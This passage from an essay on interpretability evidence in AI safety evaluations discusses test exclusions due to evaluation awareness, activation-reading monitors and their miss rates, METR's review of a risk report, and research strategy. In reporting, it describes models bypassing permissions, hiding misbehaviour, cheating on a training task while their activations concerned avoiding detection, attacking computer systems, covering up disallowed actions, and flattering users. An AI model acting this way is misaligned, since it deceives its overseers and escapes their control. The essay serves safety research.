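Even if the rates are accurate, they only modestly weaken the evidence from the tests. With 16% of 1,000 coding tests excluded, 840 clean results would still limit the true misbehaviour rate to about 0.4%. This assumes that the model would have behaved similarly in the excluded tests. If it suspected a test mainly when the opportunity to do harm was most obvious, the exclusions would remove the tests that mattered most.

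The autoencoder added an estimate of unvoiced suspicion, which the transcripts lacked. But Anthropic already knew that its models sometimes voiced suspicion, and the new figures mostly strengthened an existing doubt about its tests.

Autoencoders gave more practical help with an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The transcripts showed the fault but not its cause. The autoencoders' descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. Researchers can read that data themselves, so they don't have to trust the descriptions that led them to it.

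### What a transcript would have shown anyway

Anthropic's system cards also use readings to interpret misbehaviour. *Would this change your answer?* cites two such claims, that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate and that it knew its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, point out that the first claim is reassuring only because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had thought this was wrong. That is a prediction about a different situation, and the tools did not improve such predictions in CHIVE. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on readings as only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

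The timing of a reading adds to the uncertainty, because researchers often take it after the model has acted, and a representation of a past deception could be very different from an intention to deceive. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, for example, the autoencoder's descriptions were about avoiding detection. To conclude that the model had planned to hide its cheating, an investigator would want similar descriptions from before it cheated, and some evidence that removing the representations they describe changed what it did.

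Most case studies in system cards also don't compare the tools' findings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues say that without this comparison, it is generally impossible to tell how much the tools added. A tool's reading may repeat what the model's written reasoning already suggested, which can be useful as corroboration but should not count as a separate discovery.

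The comparison would take little work. Before anyone opens the tool, one investigator could read the transcript and list the likely explanations, with a probability for each. A second investigator could do the same using both the transcript and the tool's readings. The system card could then report which conclusions appeared only in the second list, and which of those survived an independent test.

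Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that real investigations may suit the tools better than CHIVE did, partly because investigators can concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising. But invented details can also be specific and surprising, so investigators who select outputs this way risk being misled.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Outside evaluators must decide how much to rely on interpretability evidence. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the tests of its alignment.

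By August, Anthropic was making a broader argument about its newer models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. It also says that severe misalignment that Anthropic does not know about, and that affects the model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely. Four arguments support that second claim:

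- Anthropic's experience with earlier models.
- Its experience with training processes that it designed to be adversarial.
- An analysis of how it trained the current models.
- The results of its alignment assessment.

Further claims are about monitoring and other safeguards that might prevent a misaligned model from causing harm. Interpretability evidence is most directly relevant to the alignment assessment. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

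METR published its response in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. It did not base this judgment on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

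If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, the risk is low whether or not anyone could detect the plan, so an argument from limited capability provides little evidence about whether the tools work. This argument becomes weaker with each more capable model, and a developer then has to rely more on evidence about what the model is disposed to do, which is the part of the case METR found unconvincing.

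The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Jurkovic and colleagues did not test the interpretability tools themselves, so their doubts concern the evidence and reasoning that Anthropic gave them. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during that process.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The stated reason is greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The explanation does not mention any reading of the models' activations.

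### Monitors that read activations

A developer can keep looking for misbehaviour after release, usually by having software read a model's outputs and written reasoning. This works less well if the model does more of its processing without writing it down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

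This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact, but this has proved difficult. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of actual misbehaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to these decisions.

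Translating activations into text has worked better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. This is quick progress, since in May Anthropic described natural language autoencoders as too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. But Lindsey says the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An unreliable activation monitor can still be worth running alongside a monitor that reads text. If the text monitor misses 20% of cases and the activation monitor misses 50%, together they miss 10% if their errors are independent. But if the activation monitor catches only cases that the text monitor also catches, together they still miss 20%. The activation monitor's added value therefore depends on how many cases it catches that the text monitor misses, which can't be determined from its detection rate alone.

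False alarms also limit the usefulness of monitoring. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.5% of conversations would produce 5,000 false alarms per million conversations, which people or other models would have to review. These reviewers might give too much weight to the monitor's description of the model's reasoning because it is written in fluent prose.

### Judging tools by what they can do

In Nanda's view, none of the years of research aimed at a nearly complete understanding of models helped with the problem in the Sonnet case. Subtracting the difference between the activations on two prompts did work. He concludes that researchers should start with a result they want, such as a model that doesn't think it is being tested, choose a task that stands in for it and has an objective measure of success, and then try simple methods first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels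 and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same approach for their team at Google DeepMind and also uses the Sonnet work as its motivating example.

Nanda's second case is his own team's research on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of 2024, the team tried to make autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations more accurately. Nanda says he learned little from this, because a better score did not show that the autoencoder was useful. The team learned more from testing autoencoders on tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but steering vectors and linear probes did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

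The first of those findings fits one AuditBench success, in which features about regulation led an agent to ask the right questions, but less so the small average benefit of sparse autoencoders across AuditBench's models.

Nanda does not want every project to have an immediate use. He encourages researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time, and his team aims for two weeks. After that, they look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. He insists on both, because a tool can succeed on a task that has little to do with safety.

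Researchers disagree about whether CHIVE, for example, meets that standard. It has measurable right answers but consists mostly of simple behaviour.

The strongest reply from people who want a fuller understanding is that a testable task needs a known answer, so such tasks mostly cover faults that someone has already thought of. Anthropic's researchers could suppress Sonnet's recognition that it was being tested because they already suspected it. A developer with many such methods might still have no way to find a fault that nobody had imagined, whereas a good enough account of the whole model could reveal it. Research towards such an account might also take years to help with any task, and checking progress every two weeks could lead people to abandon it too soon. *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time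 towards this aim.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives an example of what ordinary testing can miss. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively and encourage impulsive behaviour. OpenAI had tested the model, but the problem became clear only when users reported it. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in this conclusion, argues that the tests gave OpenAI little insight into what the update had changed inside the model. The example shows that the tests failed, but nobody has shown that looking inside the model would have caught the problem sooner. A better black-box test might have caught it, since flattery is easy to see in a model's answers.

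Nanda answers the larger argument by saying that researchers easily fool themselves without an objective check on their work. He also thinks it is too narrow a goal to understand a model completely enough to prove it free of deception. An incomplete account can't provide that proof, because the deception might be in the unexplained part. He thinks investigating suspicious acts is a more achievable use of interpretability. For example, if a model put a serious security flaw into important monitoring code, it might have done so deliberately or out of confusion. People would probably not respond properly without a rigorous account of what had happened and why.

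The two approaches partly overlap. Lindsey's team has moved towards developers' current problems, but it still does basic research into how models process information and how training shapes their behaviour in new situations.
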